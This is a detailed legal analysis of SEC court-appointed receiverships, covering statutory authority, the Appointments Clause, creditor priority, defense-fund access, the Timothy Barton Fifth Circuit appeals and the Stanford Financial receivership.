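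Mace and colleagues are wrong that receivers work at the agency's direction, since receivers answer to the judge. Their historical argument is stronger, because if Scalia's date is a strict cutoff, the railroad receiverships came too late to count as precedent, and the government loses its best examples of receivers running a business.

The same four lawmakers read the words "for the benefit of investors" in section 78u(d)(5), the 2002 statute on which the SEC relies, as limiting courts to restoring what investors lost. That reading has been harder to defend since *Sripetch*. *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026) attributes the ruling to "traditional equitable principles", which do not require a loss.

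### Statutes that name a receiver or trustee

Congress has often explicitly authorized receivers. The Alliance collected most of the examples below, and the SEC cited the two on small and rural business investment companies in its brief.

| Law | Who makes the appointment | What the receiver or trustee takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 12 U.S.C. § 191(a) | Comptroller of the Currency | Uninsured national banks |
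| 12 U.S.C. § 1821(c) | Banking regulators | Failing banks and savings institutions |
| 12 U.S.C. § 2183(b) | Farm Credit Administration Board | Farm Credit lenders |
| 12 U.S.C. § 4617 | Director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency | Housing-finance companies it regulates |
| Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, § 11(f), since repealed | A court, which could appoint the SEC itself | Utility holding companies |
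| Investment Company Act of 1940, 15 U.S.C. § 80a-41(d) | A court | Investment companies, such as mutual funds |
| 15 U.S.C. § 687c | A court | Small business investment companies |
| 7 U.S.C. § 2009cc-12(b) | A court | Rural business investment companies |
| 28 U.S.C. § 3103 | A court | Property in certain federal debt-collection cases |

The first four prove little because an agency has no inherent power to take over a company, so Congress had to grant it. The argument over SEC receivers is about what a court can do without such a grant. The laws addressed to courts are better evidence, especially the Investment Company Act. Congress passed it six years after the main securities statute, and the SEC enforces both. The Act lets a court "take exclusive jurisdiction and possession" of an investment company, with its books and assets, and appoint a trustee who can sell the assets with the court's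 approval. By contrast, the "equitable relief" clause in section 78u(d)(5) does not mention possession, books, sales, trustees or receivers.

The Alliance found no sign in the legislative history that Congress was thinking of receivers when it passed section 78u(d)(5). It also cites section 754 of title 28, which sets out where receivers must file their papers. Neighboring provisions expressly let courts appoint clerks, law clerks, court reporters and bailiffs, but section 754 has no such language for receivers. The Alliance argues that Congress therefore assumed some other law had already authorized the receiver. It suggests section 3103 as one such law, but Congress enacted section 754 in 1948 and section 3103 in 1990. More likely, Congress in 1948 had in mind the receivers whom equity courts were already appointing.

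*Liu* further weakens the argument from silence, because the justices allowed disgorgement under section 78u(d)(5) before Congress had authorized it by name. The 1940 wording also helps the government a little. Congress described the court as acting "as a court of equity" when it takes possession, which suggests Congress regarded such a takeover as something equity courts do.

The comparison of statutes shows that section 78u(d)(5) would be a strange way to create a new power over companies. It does much less to weaken the view that Congress was referring to remedies that courts already gave. The clearer 1940 wording would not help an SEC lawyer who wanted a receiver over an AI developer, because a developer would not normally be an investment company.

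### Whether a receiver is an officer of the United States

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president nominates officers of the United States and the Senate confirms them. For "inferior officers", Congress may "by Law" leave the choice to the president, a court or the head of a department. The Alliance argues that an SEC receiver is at least an inferior officer, that Congress has passed no law letting courts appoint one in these cases, and that Barton's receiver therefore held his post unconstitutionally. This conclusion depends on the claim that no statute authorizes the appointment. If section 78u(d)(5) does authorize receivers, the Alliance has only a footnote, where it suggests that even an express statute would probably have constitutional problems.

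The Alliance argues that a receiver is an officer by listing the powers of Barton's receiver, which were much like those in the Par Funding order. It relies on *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that the SEC's in-house judges were officers and that agency staff could not appoint them.

Under *Lucia*, though, an officer must not only have significant authority but also hold a continuing position established by law. A receiver's job is created by one judge's order and ends with the case, and the Supreme Court has said since the nineteenth century that occasional or temporary work does not make someone an officer. This answer is good but incomplete, because in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) the justices treated an independent counsel as an officer even though a court had appointed her for a single investigation.

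A better way to distinguish a receiver from the independent counsel is by whom each acts for. The independent counsel prosecuted crimes for the United States, while a receiver who sues a company's former lawyer or lender is pursuing the company's own claim, as its managers could have done. The weakest part of the Alliance's argument is its claim that receivers conduct this litigation "as an agent of the government". The receiver does share findings with the SEC and may have to consult its lawyers, but the judge gives the instructions and any recovery goes into the receivership estate.

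The Alliance also makes the more practical complaint that the judge who appoints and supervises the receiver often decides the lawsuits the receiver brings against outsiders. The Alliance is right that this is uncomfortable, whether or not the receiver is an officer, because a judge who has approved the receiver's strategy and fees then has to be neutral about the result.

Barton did not raise the Appointments Clause, and Solicitor General Sauer did not answer the Alliance on it.

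### Who gets paid first

The Alliance calls SEC receiverships an "ad hoc, non-statutory shadow" version of bankruptcy. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make uniform bankruptcy laws, and the Bankruptcy Code that Congress enacted sets the order in which creditors and shareholders are paid. Secured lenders collect from their collateral, followed by suppliers, landlords and other unsecured creditors, and then shareholders. Section 510(b) ranks shareholders' fraud claims no higher than their shares, so they can't move ahead of creditors by suing for fraud. The theory is that shareholders accept more risk in return for a chance at the profits, while creditors lend partly because shareholders absorb losses first.

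A receiver can propose a different order for paying claims. A *Law360* article by two defense lawyers describes the case of Direct Lending Investments, a failed private fund whose chief executive had allegedly overcharged investors by about $11 million in fees. In December 2020 a California judge approved a plan for about $285 million that paid investors in full before general unsecured creditors received anything. Former officers who wanted the company to cover their legal costs ranked lower still. The lawyers complain that the receiver did not explain his treatment of the unsecured creditors, but they also quote his reason, that courts commonly prefer innocent investors in a fraud to other creditors without collateral.

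Suppose a company has $60 million left after costs. It owes $20 million to a bank whose loan is fully secured and $40 million to suppliers. Shareholders put in another $50 million because of false statements. Leaving out wages, taxes and other special claims, the two systems could divide the money like this:

| Who | Claim | Bankruptcy | Receivership that puts investors first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured bank | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
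| Suppliers | $40 million | $40 million | $0 |
| Defrauded shareholders | $50 million | $0 | $40 million |

The choice of procedure moves $40 million from the suppliers to the shareholders. A receivership judge could instead treat the two groups equally, and each would recover about 44 cents on the dollar. The gap between the systems is smaller if the investors bought notes instead of shares, as many victims of Ponzi schemes do, because noteholders are creditors in bankruptcy too, and it disappears if the company can pay everyone. The Alliance's press release, *NCLA Asks SCOTUS to Hear Suit* (2025), describes the targets as "bankrupt companies", but the SEC doesn't have to prove a company insolvent to put it into receivership.

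Defenders of the practice can say that bankruptcy is not compulsory, that many insolvent companies close without it, and that the Bankruptcy Code has rules for a company already in receivership when someone files a petition. But those rules generally require the receiver to give the property to the bankruptcy trustee, so Congress evidently expected bankruptcy to take over from receivership. The usual SEC order prevents that by forbidding anyone except the receiver to file. The Second Circuit upheld such a ban in *SEC v. Byers* (2010).

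This is the critics' strongest policy argument. Scalia argued similarly in *Grupo Mexicano* that courts shouldn't invent new remedies because they might upset the balance between debtors and creditors that Congress has struck in bankruptcy and other laws. The critics' argument supports limiting how a receiver divides the money and letting creditors file petitions, but it doesn't show that a court can't appoint someone to protect the property.

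Mace and colleagues also object that a receivership pays for itself, which lets the SEC carry on enforcement without an appropriation from Congress. The constitutional rule they cite concerns money drawn from the Treasury, but a receiver spends the company's money. That money might otherwise have gone to investors, so they are the ones with reason to complain.

### Money for a criminal defense

Federal prosecutors charged Barton with wire fraud, conspiracy and securities fraud around the time the SEC sued him. The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right to hire any qualified lawyer he can afford. Barton says the receivership took everything he would have used to pay one.

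*Brief of Amicus Curiae Ken Paxton, Attorney General of Texas* (Paxton, 2025) sets out the three Supreme Court cases on seizures of this kind. In *Caplin & Drysdale* (1989), the Court held that a defendant has no right to pay lawyers with the proceeds of crime. In *Monsanto*, decided the same day, it let the government freeze such assets before trial if there is probable cause to think they are forfeitable. In *Luis* (2016), a health-care fraud case, five justices held that the government could not freeze money unconnected to the alleged crime if the defendant needed it for her lawyer. Four of them weighed her interest against the government's, and the fifth, Justice Clarence Thomas, relied on the common law, which protected untainted property until conviction.

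None of these cases settles what to do with a whole company that received some tainted money. Barton says the courts took companies worth tens of millions of dollars because of alleged benefits worth thousands. The forfeiture statute in the 1989 cases covered only the proceeds of crime and property that came from them. Lummis argues that Congress usually carefully defines what prosecutors can seize before trial, and that a court should not read section 78u(d)(5) to allow more by implication.

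Sauer answered that the receivership covered companies but not Barton's personal assets, that the trial judge had linked each company to investors' money, and that Barton had never asked for a particular sum or shown that he needed one. A court can release money from a receivership for legal fees, as it can from an asset freeze.

Barton disputes much of this. He says the receivership includes his only home, and that companies he owns are as much his property as the money in *Luis* was the defendant's. Both men could be right about the house if one of the companies held it. Barton also says he asked the trial judge to set money aside and that the judge ignored the request. Sauer concedes that Barton raised the subject but says he did so briefly and named no amount.

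Sauer's point about the missing figure is his strongest, because a judge cannot easily release money without knowing how much is needed. His point about corporate form is weaker. An entrepreneur may own almost nothing except company shares, and a rule that ignored those shares would protect founders less than people who keep their savings in a bank. If a defendant proves a need, the sensible remedy is to release some untainted money rather than end the receivership. The right applies only in criminal prosecutions, so it would not help the managers of a company that faced an SEC lawsuit but no criminal charges.

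### What the justices left undecided

The Supreme Court declined to hear Barton's case in March 2026 without giving reasons, and its refusal set no precedent. The justices accept a small share of the petitions they receive, and they can turn down a case that raises an important question if the case is poorly suited to settling it.

Sauer had given them grounds to think so by objecting that Barton raised his main arguments too late. Barton's two appeals about the receivership concerned the standard for appointing a receiver and which companies belonged in the estate. He had not raised the statute or the Sixth Amendment right to counsel in those appeals, so the Fifth Circuit had not ruled on either.

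Barton replied that he had preserved everything. He wrote that nobody needs to cite section 78u(d)(5) because "everyone knows" that it is the source of the authority. That answer is weak because the dispute is over whether it is the source. He had a stronger argument that he had preserved the issue of money for his defense. His appeal brief had listed it as an issue and given it its own section, although without mentioning the Sixth Amendment. The Alliance raised the arguments about the Appointments Clause and the bankruptcy system, and the justices rarely decide a question that only an outsider has raised.

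To get a ruling on these questions, a company would have to argue in the trial court and again on appeal that no statute authorizes the receiver, then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Barton told the justices that few people could afford to do this once a receiver controls their assets. Sauer answered that many defendants have appealed their receiverships and that Barton had won one of his appeals.

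## What the regulator must show and which companies the order can reach

A company that can't persuade a judge that SEC receiverships are unlawful can still argue that the SEC hasn't shown enough to justify a receiver, and that some of the company's affiliates don't belong in the receivership estate. Timothy Barton won on both points in the Fifth Circuit in 2023, but the same court ruled against him on both in 2025.

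### The loans and the first order

Barton develops real estate in Texas. He and two partners used nine companies to borrow money from investors in China, and each company promised to buy a particular piece of land and build houses on it. According to the SEC's allegations, which the Fifth Circuit summarized in August 2023, the companies raised about $26.3 million from more than 100 people between 2017 and 2019. Only two of the nine bought the land they had promised to buy, using $2.6 million that investors had lent for other projects. The SEC says the remaining $23.7 million went to Barton's personal expenses, unrelated property, political contributions, and payments to his partners and earlier investors.

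The SEC sued on September 23, 2022, and soon asked for a receiver over every company that Barton controlled, directly or indirectly. Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in Dallas agreed on October 18 but chose his own receiver instead of the agency's candidate, according to the SEC's brief to the Supreme Court. Within two weeks the receiver had found more than a hundred other companies, and Starr added 126 of them to the order by name.

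In November Starr paused the SEC's lawsuit until the end of Barton's criminal case but let the receiver keep working. By April 2025 Barton still hadn't filed an answer to the complaint, and discovery hadn't started. The evidence the SEC presents when it asks for a receiver can therefore be the only evidence a judge weighs for years, and the receiver may sell much of the property in that time.

### An easier test and a harder one

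Starr relied on a test from a 1981 case about a Texas securities dealer. The dealer had sold about $9 million of securities to five institutions and promised to buy them back at a price that would earn the buyers 11% annual interest. It told the buyers that outside custodians would hold the securities, but it never deposited them and failed to buy them back. The trial judge issued a preliminary injunction, an order forbidding certain conduct while a lawsuit is pending, and twelve days later appointed a receiver.

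Judge Tate (1981), in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. First Financial Group of Texas*, upheld both orders. He quoted a 1963 Seventh Circuit decision under which a court can use its equitable powers after a "prima facie showing of fraud and mismanagement", meaning evidence that would be sufficient if nobody rebutted it. The reasoning is that it would make little sense for a judge to forbid managers to commit fraud and then leave them in charge of the victims' money.

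Under *First Financial*, a company also can't avoid a receiver by going into bankruptcy first. Someone had filed a bankruptcy petition against the dealer five days before the appointment. A petition normally halts attempts to take a debtor's property, but Tate held that the halt doesn't apply when a court appoints a receiver to help an agency enforce the law. Ten of Barton's companies had filed for bankruptcy in the weeks before the SEC sued, and Starr relied on the same exception when he appointed the receiver.

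The harder test comes from *Netsphere v. Baron*, a 2012 Fifth Circuit decision in a dispute over internet domain names. Jeffrey Baron had agreed to settle the dispute but kept hiring lawyers and firing them without paying them. A trial judge put his personal property and his companies into receivership on the day a bankruptcy trustee asked for it, without notifying him. The aim was mainly to pay the lawyers and stop him from hiring more.

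The Fifth Circuit reversed. It found no authority for using a receivership to control a troublesome litigant, or to set money aside for lawyers who had no collateral and no court judgment. It described a receivership as "an extraordinary remedy" and wrote that a court can order one only if:

- there is a clear necessity to protect someone's interest in property;
- money damages and less drastic equitable remedies are inadequate;
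- the benefits outweigh the burdens on the people affected.

*Netsphere* was not a securities case, and the judges distinguished SEC suits because the company's assets are the subject of those suits. Barton still argued that the same test should apply to him, and in August 2023 the Fifth Circuit agreed. Judge James Graves wrote that *First Financial* covers cases in which the SEC already has an injunction and wants a receiver to help carry it out. The SEC had not obtained an injunction against Barton before asking for the receiver, so it had to satisfy *Netsphere*.

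Starr's order didn't discuss lesser remedies or the burdens on Barton. The SEC pointed to reasons Starr gave later, when he refused to suspend the receivership during the appeal. Graves wouldn't consider them because they relied partly on events after the appointment. He also held that Starr should not have included every company Barton controlled without first finding that each had received or benefited from investors' money.

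The companies did not return to Barton immediately, because Graves delayed the reversal's effect until 90 days after the appeals court's formal mandate. This gave Starr time to decide whether to appoint a receiver again. In the meantime, Graves barred the receiver from selling anything, including property whose sale Starr had already approved. The compromise was sensible, since ending the receivership at once would have let Barton spend or move the money, and letting sales continue would have left him little to recover.

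### How the SEC can still get the easier test

Under the 2023 ruling, the SEC can often bring its case under *First Financial* by getting an injunction before it asks for a receiver. The clearest example is *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Gopala Krishnan, et al* (2024), in the Eastern District of Texas. The SEC accused three men and their companies of raising about $129.7 million from more than 360 people, mainly in the Indian community, by promoting a supposedly patented trading strategy. The judge issued a temporary restraining order in October 2023, and in November the defendants agreed to a preliminary injunction without admitting anything.

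When the SEC later asked for a receiver, the defendants argued that an injunction they had agreed to should not trigger the easier test. The judge called this "puzzling" and appointed the receiver in March 2024. He reasoned that a receiver helps carry out an injunction whether or not the parties agreed to it, and noted that he had already found a prima facie case when he issued the restraining order. Defendants who accept an injunction, often to avoid a public hearing on the evidence, may therefore also make it easier for the SEC to remove them, at least in Texas.

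The two tests differ less than they did when the judge decided that case. Under *First Financial*, the SEC could get a preliminary injunction by showing a reasonable likelihood that the defendant was violating the securities laws or about to do so. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to use the traditional four-part test unless Congress has clearly said otherwise. The party asking for an injunction must show that:

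- it is likely to win;
- irreparable harm is likely without the injunction;
- the balance of hardships favors it;
- the injunction is in the public interest.

The Fifth Circuit applied this test to the SEC in Barton's second appeal, so an SEC lawyer who gets an injunction first must now prove much of what *Netsphere* requires, including a risk of harm and a favorable balance of hardships. The main requirement the lawyer can still avoid is showing that lesser remedies would fail.

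*Netsphere*'s three requirements don't include a showing that the SEC will probably win the lawsuit. In 1975, the Fifth Circuit upheld a receivership in a private case, *Bookout v. First National Mortgage and Discount Company Inc*, after considering the probability of success, the appearance of fraud, the danger to the collateral and the balance of the equities. Judges applying *Netsphere* presumably also consider the strength of the case, since they can't identify "defrauded investors" otherwise, but an explicit requirement would be better.

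### Whether the loans were securities

Late in 2023 the SEC asked Judge Starr for a new receivership over 82 companies. He reappointed the same receiver over only 54 of them and separately froze the assets of Barton's other companies. Barton appealed again. Judge Don Willett wrote the April 2025 opinion for a panel of two.

Barton argued that the lawsuit didn't belong in federal court at all, because the loans weren't securities. If he was right, the SEC had no case. The statutory definition of a security includes both notes and "investment contracts", and the Supreme Court defined the latter in *SEC v. Howey* (1946). The Fifth Circuit found that Barton's loans met all four parts of the *Howey* test:

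| Part of the test | How the court applied it |
|---|---|
| An investment of money | The lenders handed over money for a promised return. Barton said they mainly wanted a reason to move it to the United States, but his marketing had called the loans overseas real estate investments. |
| A common enterprise | All the lenders depended on Barton's skill in developing the land and repaying them. |
| An expectation of profit | The loans promised 10% interest, and the marketing promised more profit than overseas bonds. |
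| Profit from other people's efforts | The lenders' returns depended entirely on Barton and Wall, the builder who was one of his partners. |

Barton's best objection was that he and the lenders had no common enterprise, because they were entitled to a fixed repayment however well the projects did, so their fortunes weren't linked to his expertise. Willett answered that an investment with a fixed return can still be a security, as the Supreme Court held in 2004, and that the lenders would be repaid only if Barton avoided default.

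The result is probably right, but that second point would also apply to an ordinary bank loan to a business, since every lender depends on the borrower to avoid default. These loans were different because Barton's side marketed them to more than 100 people as investments and pooled their money. The Fifth Circuit also defines a common enterprise relatively broadly. The Seventh Circuit, for example, requires investors to share their fortunes with one another, so reliance on the same promoter isn't enough there.

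Starr had not expressly decided whether the loans were securities when he appointed the receiver. The Fifth Circuit treated that finding as implied, and added that any error was harmless because he had made the finding explicitly when he froze the other assets. That is lenient for a question that the whole case depends on. The leniency matters mainly to businesses that raise money through unusual contracts, because ordinary company shares are securities without the *Howey* test.

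### Applying *Netsphere* to Barton

**Clear necessity.** The court found that Barton, neglect and creditors each threatened the investors' property. After the SEC sued, Barton had spent at least several hundred thousand dollars traceable to investors on expenses including lawyers, credit card bills, car payments, his family and his home mortgage. He had also bought a private plane. The properties included an operating hotel, apartment complexes and half-developed land, which needed someone to manage them. All but one of the properties in the first receivership carried debt, and foreclosures would have cost the estate millions of dollars. A receivership came with a litigation stay that could hold off the lenders while the receiver negotiated.

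Barton wanted the court to require a significant and imminent risk that assets would disappear, such as cash that a defendant could send abroad. The Fifth Circuit refused to add that requirement. It said *Netsphere* had mentioned fraud, mismanagement and the dissipation of assets as grounds for a receiver, without any such limit. It also said that Barton's spending amounted to asset flight.

**Lesser remedies.** Barton proposed to stay in charge under a monitor and an injunction. He would have needed approval to sell or mortgage property, borrow, or spend more than a set amount. Starr had rejected a monitor and an asset freeze separately but had never considered them together, so the appeals judges evaluated the combination themselves.

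The judges rejected a monitor for three reasons. A monitor would have left Barton with some control over the investors' property, and would not have stopped foreclosures and lawsuits. Barton had also been in contempt of court for disobeying the first receivership order, so the judges saw no reason to expect him to obey a monitor. They acknowledged that some monitors might have the power to approve transactions, and cited one at the investment firm GPB Capital.

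The contempt finding is the most persuasive of these reasons. The argument about control would rule out every monitorship, because a monitor always leaves the managers in place. Managers who have obeyed earlier orders and whose company isn't facing foreclosure would have a much better case for a monitor than Barton had.

**Benefits and burdens.** The court listed the same benefits again and concluded that they outweighed the hardship to Barton, who it said bore "the only real burdens". It overlooked the secured lenders, who could not foreclose while the stay lasted. The judges might still have found that the benefits were greater, but as they applied this requirement, it added almost nothing to the other two.

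Appeals courts reverse these decisions only for an abuse of discretion, which Willett called "a high bar". A different trial judge might have accepted a monitor on similar facts and also been affirmed. Under Barton's case, a judge in the Fifth Circuit may therefore appoint a receiver on such facts but does not have to.

### Which companies belong in the estate

The SEC originally argued that Barton had mixed the money so thoroughly that the receivership could include every company he controlled. It relied on a 1993 case in which the Fifth Circuit let a judge freeze everything certain defendants owned because they wouldn't help trace the proceeds of an alleged fraud. Graves thought that case supported a temporary freeze while the SEC traced the money, but not a receivership. He wrote that a court can put property into receivership only if that property is the subject of the lawsuit.

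Graves therefore limited any new receivership to companies that had "received or benefitted from assets traceable to" the alleged fraud. A company can fall under this rule without ever holding investors' money, for instance if someone else used that money to buy property for it.

The SEC applied the rule by tracing investors' money from account to account. A staff accountant used bank records to identify investors' deposits and follow them to where they were spent. Barton complained that the accountant was not a certified public accountant and that tracing money through so many companies required an expert. The judges disagreed, noting that his own expert had done no tracing and had not identified any company that Starr had wrongly included. Barton also faulted the SEC for not using his companies' books, but he had refused to hand over many of them.

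Barton had a better objection to the receiver's testimony, which was that the SEC should not be able to justify the second order with evidence the receiver had collected under the first, since the Fifth Circuit had thrown that order out. The judges replied that courts routinely hear from receivers and that this one was especially useful because his job had been tracing funds. The usefulness of his evidence doesn't explain why the SEC should be allowed to rely on it when he collected it under an improper appointment.

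Barton's most important objection was that the rule doesn't require a company to have received a large amount of investors' money or to have kept it. A judge may put an entire company into receivership even if it owns a $20 million apartment building, received only $50,000 of investors' money and returned it a week later. Barton said a receivership should cover only companies with "substantial amounts" of investors' money, and that a lien or an injunction would protect the rest.

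The judges gave several reasons for refusing:

- The 2023 panel had set no such limit, and a later panel can't change an earlier panel's rule.
- Barton had asked for the "received or benefited" rule himself in his first appeal.
- A limit would reward defendants for moving money quickly between companies.
- "Substantial" was too vague to apply.

The concern about moving money is a good reason not to excuse companies that held it only briefly. The vagueness objection is weaker, because judges routinely apply vaguer words than "substantial", and the tracing that shows a company received $50,000 also shows how large a lien would protect that money. But a lien would not help much if the company was badly managed or the tracing was incomplete, and both were true of at least some of Barton's companies.

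A trial judge can still leave out a company that barely benefited. Willett called the rule "a ceiling for the receivership, not a floor", although in the next sentence he confusingly wrote that Starr had applied it as a floor. As evidence that Starr had used judgment, he cited the 28 companies that Starr excluded. According to the SEC, however, Starr excluded them because there was too little evidence that they had received or benefited from the money. The rule itself required him to exclude companies on that ground. Starr showed restraint more clearly when he did not include a parent company just because its subsidiary had benefited.

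Barton won only a partial victory, because the preliminary injunction still froze the assets of the companies left out of the receivership to give the SEC and the receiver more time to trace the money. The Fifth Circuit also upheld that freeze, because Barton had made tracing difficult by mixing funds and transferring property. Even with a tracing requirement, then, a regulator may get control of some companies in a group that keeps poor records and freeze the assets of the others.

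### What the 2026 appeals add

On March 25, 2026, five days before the Supreme Court refused to hear Barton's challenge, the Fifth Circuit rejected his argument that a receiver should keep real estate until the court decides whether the defendant broke the law. The receiver was selling an undeveloped property on Hall Street in Dallas for $6 million. Barton said *Netsphere* required "less drastic" measures than a sale unless there was an emergency. Judge Carl Stewart replied that this requirement applies to the decision to appoint a receiver, not to what the receiver does afterward. A sale need only be in the estate's best interest and follow the statutory procedure, which requires a price of at least two-thirds of the appraised value.

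This sale was easy to defend. The property was accruing about $1,023 of interest a day, and the estate expected to keep around $900,000 from the price. Interest alone would have used that up in about two years and five months. The buyer had previously offered Barton less, and Barton had no higher offer. But the same principle applies to property that isn't losing money, so a defendant who eventually wins the lawsuit may get back cash instead of the business or building the receiver took.

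Barton obstructed another sale without winning an appeal. Starr approved the sale of the Amerigold Suites, a 70-unit hotel, three times. The last buyer feared that Barton would sue, and withdrew after Barton said he would soon have the hotel back.

The same decision confirmed that Barton couldn't yet appeal two of the receiver's settlements. In one, a lender that had foreclosed on a Dallas property paid $75,000 to end a lawsuit by one of Barton's companies. In May, the Fifth Circuit dismissed his appeal of an order requiring him to clear complaints about the receivership in advance. It called the requirement a case-management tool, not an injunction. He also lost his June appeal over the litigation stay, and the court noted that he hadn't opposed the receiver's request when it was before Starr.

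Under these rulings, a company's best chance to resist a receivership is when the court decides whether to appoint a receiver. This is the only stage at which the regulator must show that no milder remedy would work, and the company can appeal the appointment immediately. Later disputes are mostly about whether the receiver is managing the estate sensibly. Appeals courts defer to the trial judge on that question, and they may not be able to hear the appeal at all.

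### Other circuits

The older decisions from other circuits generally require less than *Netsphere*. The Seventh Circuit used its prima facie test again in a case about the liquidation of City Savings. It upheld the appointment of federal receivers without deciding whether the people already handling the liquidation had broken Illinois law or acted fraudulently. The trial judge's reasonable conclusion that federal interests needed protection was enough.

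The Fourth Circuit went further in 1970, when it reversed a trial judge's refusal to appoint receivers and ordered their appointment. The judge had permanently enjoined a group of companies under common control from violating the securities laws, but instead of appointing receivers, he had approved a reorganization plan proposed by the companies and the people who controlled them.

The Second Circuit is harder to classify. In *S & P National*, it approved a receiver but warned against appointing receivers routinely. It did not use a fixed list of requirements.

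Courts differ less on which companies a receivership can reach. In the Eleventh Circuit, the Par Funding trial judge also relied on the flow of investors' money when he expanded the receivership estate, but the appeals court never ruled on whether he was right to do so.

The choice of test probably wouldn't have changed the outcome for Barton himself. Starr appointed the same receiver under both tests, and a Seventh Circuit judge would very likely have done the same. The rule about affiliates mattered more, because it reduced the receivership from well over a hundred companies to 54.

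The test matters more when managers have broken the law but aren't draining the company. *S & P National* was close to such a case, since the main violations concerned registration and reporting. Under *Netsphere*, the SEC would have had to explain why appointing new directors, filing the overdue reports and installing a monitor would not have been enough. In the Fourth Circuit case, the trial judge had found an alternative to a receiver that he considered adequate. *Netsphere* would have required the SEC to show that this alternative was inadequate, so that case might also have ended differently.

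## Stanford Financial under a receiver

On one day in February 2009, a federal court put all of Stanford Financial Group into receivership. The group had its headquarters in Houston, a bank in Antigua and other businesses across the Americas, while Timothy Barton's companies mostly owned Texas real estate. The receiver eventually recovered about $2.8 billion, more than half of it from banks that he and an investors' committee sued. He never gained control of everything the group had abroad.

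### The certificates of deposit

Stanford International Bank, based in Antigua, sold certificates of deposit (CDs), which pay interest on money deposited for a fixed term. Its owner, Allen Stanford, marketed them through his own financial advisers in the United States and Latin America. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Zacarias v. Stanford International Bank, Limited* (2019), the bank issued more than $7 billion of CDs over two decades. Stanford trained his brokers to say that the bank's investments were easy to sell, earned double-digit returns every year and had extensive insurance.

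The insurance actually came to $50 million. Much of the money went into Antiguan real estate, and only Stanford and his chief financial officer, James Davis, monitored that portfolio. The bank was a Ponzi scheme that collapsed when new deposits dried up after the 2008 financial crisis. About 18,000 investors lost around $5 billion.

Stanford is serving a 110-year prison sentence. In April 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld a $6.76 billion civil judgment against him (Perera, 2026, *5th Circ. Rejects Stanford's Bid To Overturn $6.8B SEC Win*). Investors can't expect to receive much of it, because a court declared him indigent years ago.

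Parts of the group did lawful business. The brokerage held ordinary stocks and bonds for its customers, and Stanford owned commercial banks in Antigua and Venezuela that took local deposits. The receivership covered these businesses too.

### February 2009

The SEC filed its complaint under seal so Stanford would have no warning. Judge Oldham (2024), in *Securities and Exchange Commission versus Stanford International Bank, Limited*, dates both the complaint and the appointment of the receiver, Dallas lawyer Ralph Janvey, to Tuesday, February 17. According to The Texas Lawbook, Janvey's lawyer, Kevin Sadler, walked into the Houston office that day with dozens of SEC and FBI agents.

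The order gave Janvey control of every Stanford company, imposed the usual stay on litigation, and required the defendants to move foreign assets to the United States. The American brokerage offices closed. On February 19, FBI agents found Stanford in Virginia and served him with the SEC's papers, but they did not arrest him until June.

Foreign authorities acted without waiting for Janvey. Venezuela took over the local Stanford bank on February 19, and the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank took over the Bank of Antigua the next day, after a run by depositors. Both banks later passed to new owners. On February 26, an Antiguan court appointed its own receivers over the bank that had sold the CDs.

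The freeze also covered tens of thousands of American brokerage accounts. Outside clearing firms held the securities in them, and many of the customers had never bought a CD. Janvey froze them all because some contained money from the fraud and he didn't yet know which. The judge began releasing accounts in stages in March, and customers who had received CD money waited longest. Because of the freeze, many customers could not trade during the last weeks of a stock-market crash.

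Janvey laid off most of the American staff within weeks. Other receivers have kept businesses open, but a brokerage under investigation for fraud is hard to preserve because its brokers can leave for a competitor and take their customers with them. The takeover stopped the fraud at once and secured the records. It also destroyed whatever the lawful brokerage had been worth as a going concern, although the fraud might well have done that anyway.

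### Two sets of officials for one bank

In April 2009 the Antiguan court ordered the CD bank into liquidation and appointed two liquidators. Their job, like Janvey's, was to collect the bank's assets and pursue its legal claims for the people it owed. Antigua had obvious grounds to oversee the liquidation because the bank was an Antiguan company, but Janvey argued that Stanford had run the fraud from Houston.

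Courts and authorities in other countries had to choose between Janvey and the Antiguan liquidators. English judges recognized the liquidators in 2009 and again on appeal in 2010. They applied international rules under which courts assist foreign insolvency proceedings, and decided that Janvey's receivership was not one because the SEC had obtained it to stop a fraud, under a court's general equitable powers instead of an insolvency law. A judge in Quebec chose Janvey after learning that the liquidators' staff had erased data from computers in the Montreal office. Swiss authorities recognized the liquidators and refused to recognize Janvey as the bank's representative.

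A receivership is flexible because no insolvency code governs it, but the English decision shows that a foreign judge may decline to help for the same reason.

The Antiguan court replaced its liquidators in 2011 after allegations of improper practices. The new liquidators asked Judge David Godbey, who was overseeing the receivership in Dallas, to recognize the Antiguan liquidation as the main proceeding. That would have put them in charge of the bank's assets and reduced Janvey's authority. Godbey recognized the liquidation only as a secondary proceeding in 2012, and the liquidators appealed. The two sides settled in 2013. Their cross-border protocol let each side bring claims in the countries that recognized it, so Janvey sued in the United States and the liquidators sued in Switzerland.

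The arrangement broke down in 2018, when Janvey settled with the law firm Proskauer Rose. Proskauer wanted a bar order, which permanently forbids other people to sue a party that has settled with the receiver. Godbey signed one that applied worldwide, including to the liquidators, who were suing Proskauer in Antigua. They ignored it, and when Proskauer asked Godbey to hold them in contempt, he ruled in January 2020 that he had no jurisdiction over them.

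Janvey sought a bar order again in 2023, as part of a $157 million settlement with a Swiss private bank owned by Société Générale. The liquidators were already suing the bank in Switzerland. At the hearing, Godbey told the liquidators' lawyer that saying anything more than "good morning" would submit his clients to the court's authority. The lawyer said nothing, and Godbey entered the order.

In August 2024 the Fifth Circuit struck down the order as it applied to the liquidators. Oldham reasoned that a court that controls a piece of property can decide everyone's claims to it, but an injunction binds people, so the court needs jurisdiction over each person it restrains. Judge Stephen Higginson agreed that the order could not stand, but he would have let Godbey first decide whether the liquidators had submitted to his court's jurisdiction through their years of involvement in the case. The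 Fifth Circuit denied the Swiss bank's request for a rehearing, according to Stanford International Bank Joint Liquidators' *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Decision Regarding US Bar Order*.

Oldham also mentioned in a footnote that his court had apparently never approved ordering foreign property into the United States, and he left the question open. An American receiver therefore has two dependable ways to reach assets abroad. He can pressure people whom an American judge can punish, or persuade a foreign court to recognize him. If a company has servers or subsidiaries in several countries, he could have to seek recognition from several courts, with different results.

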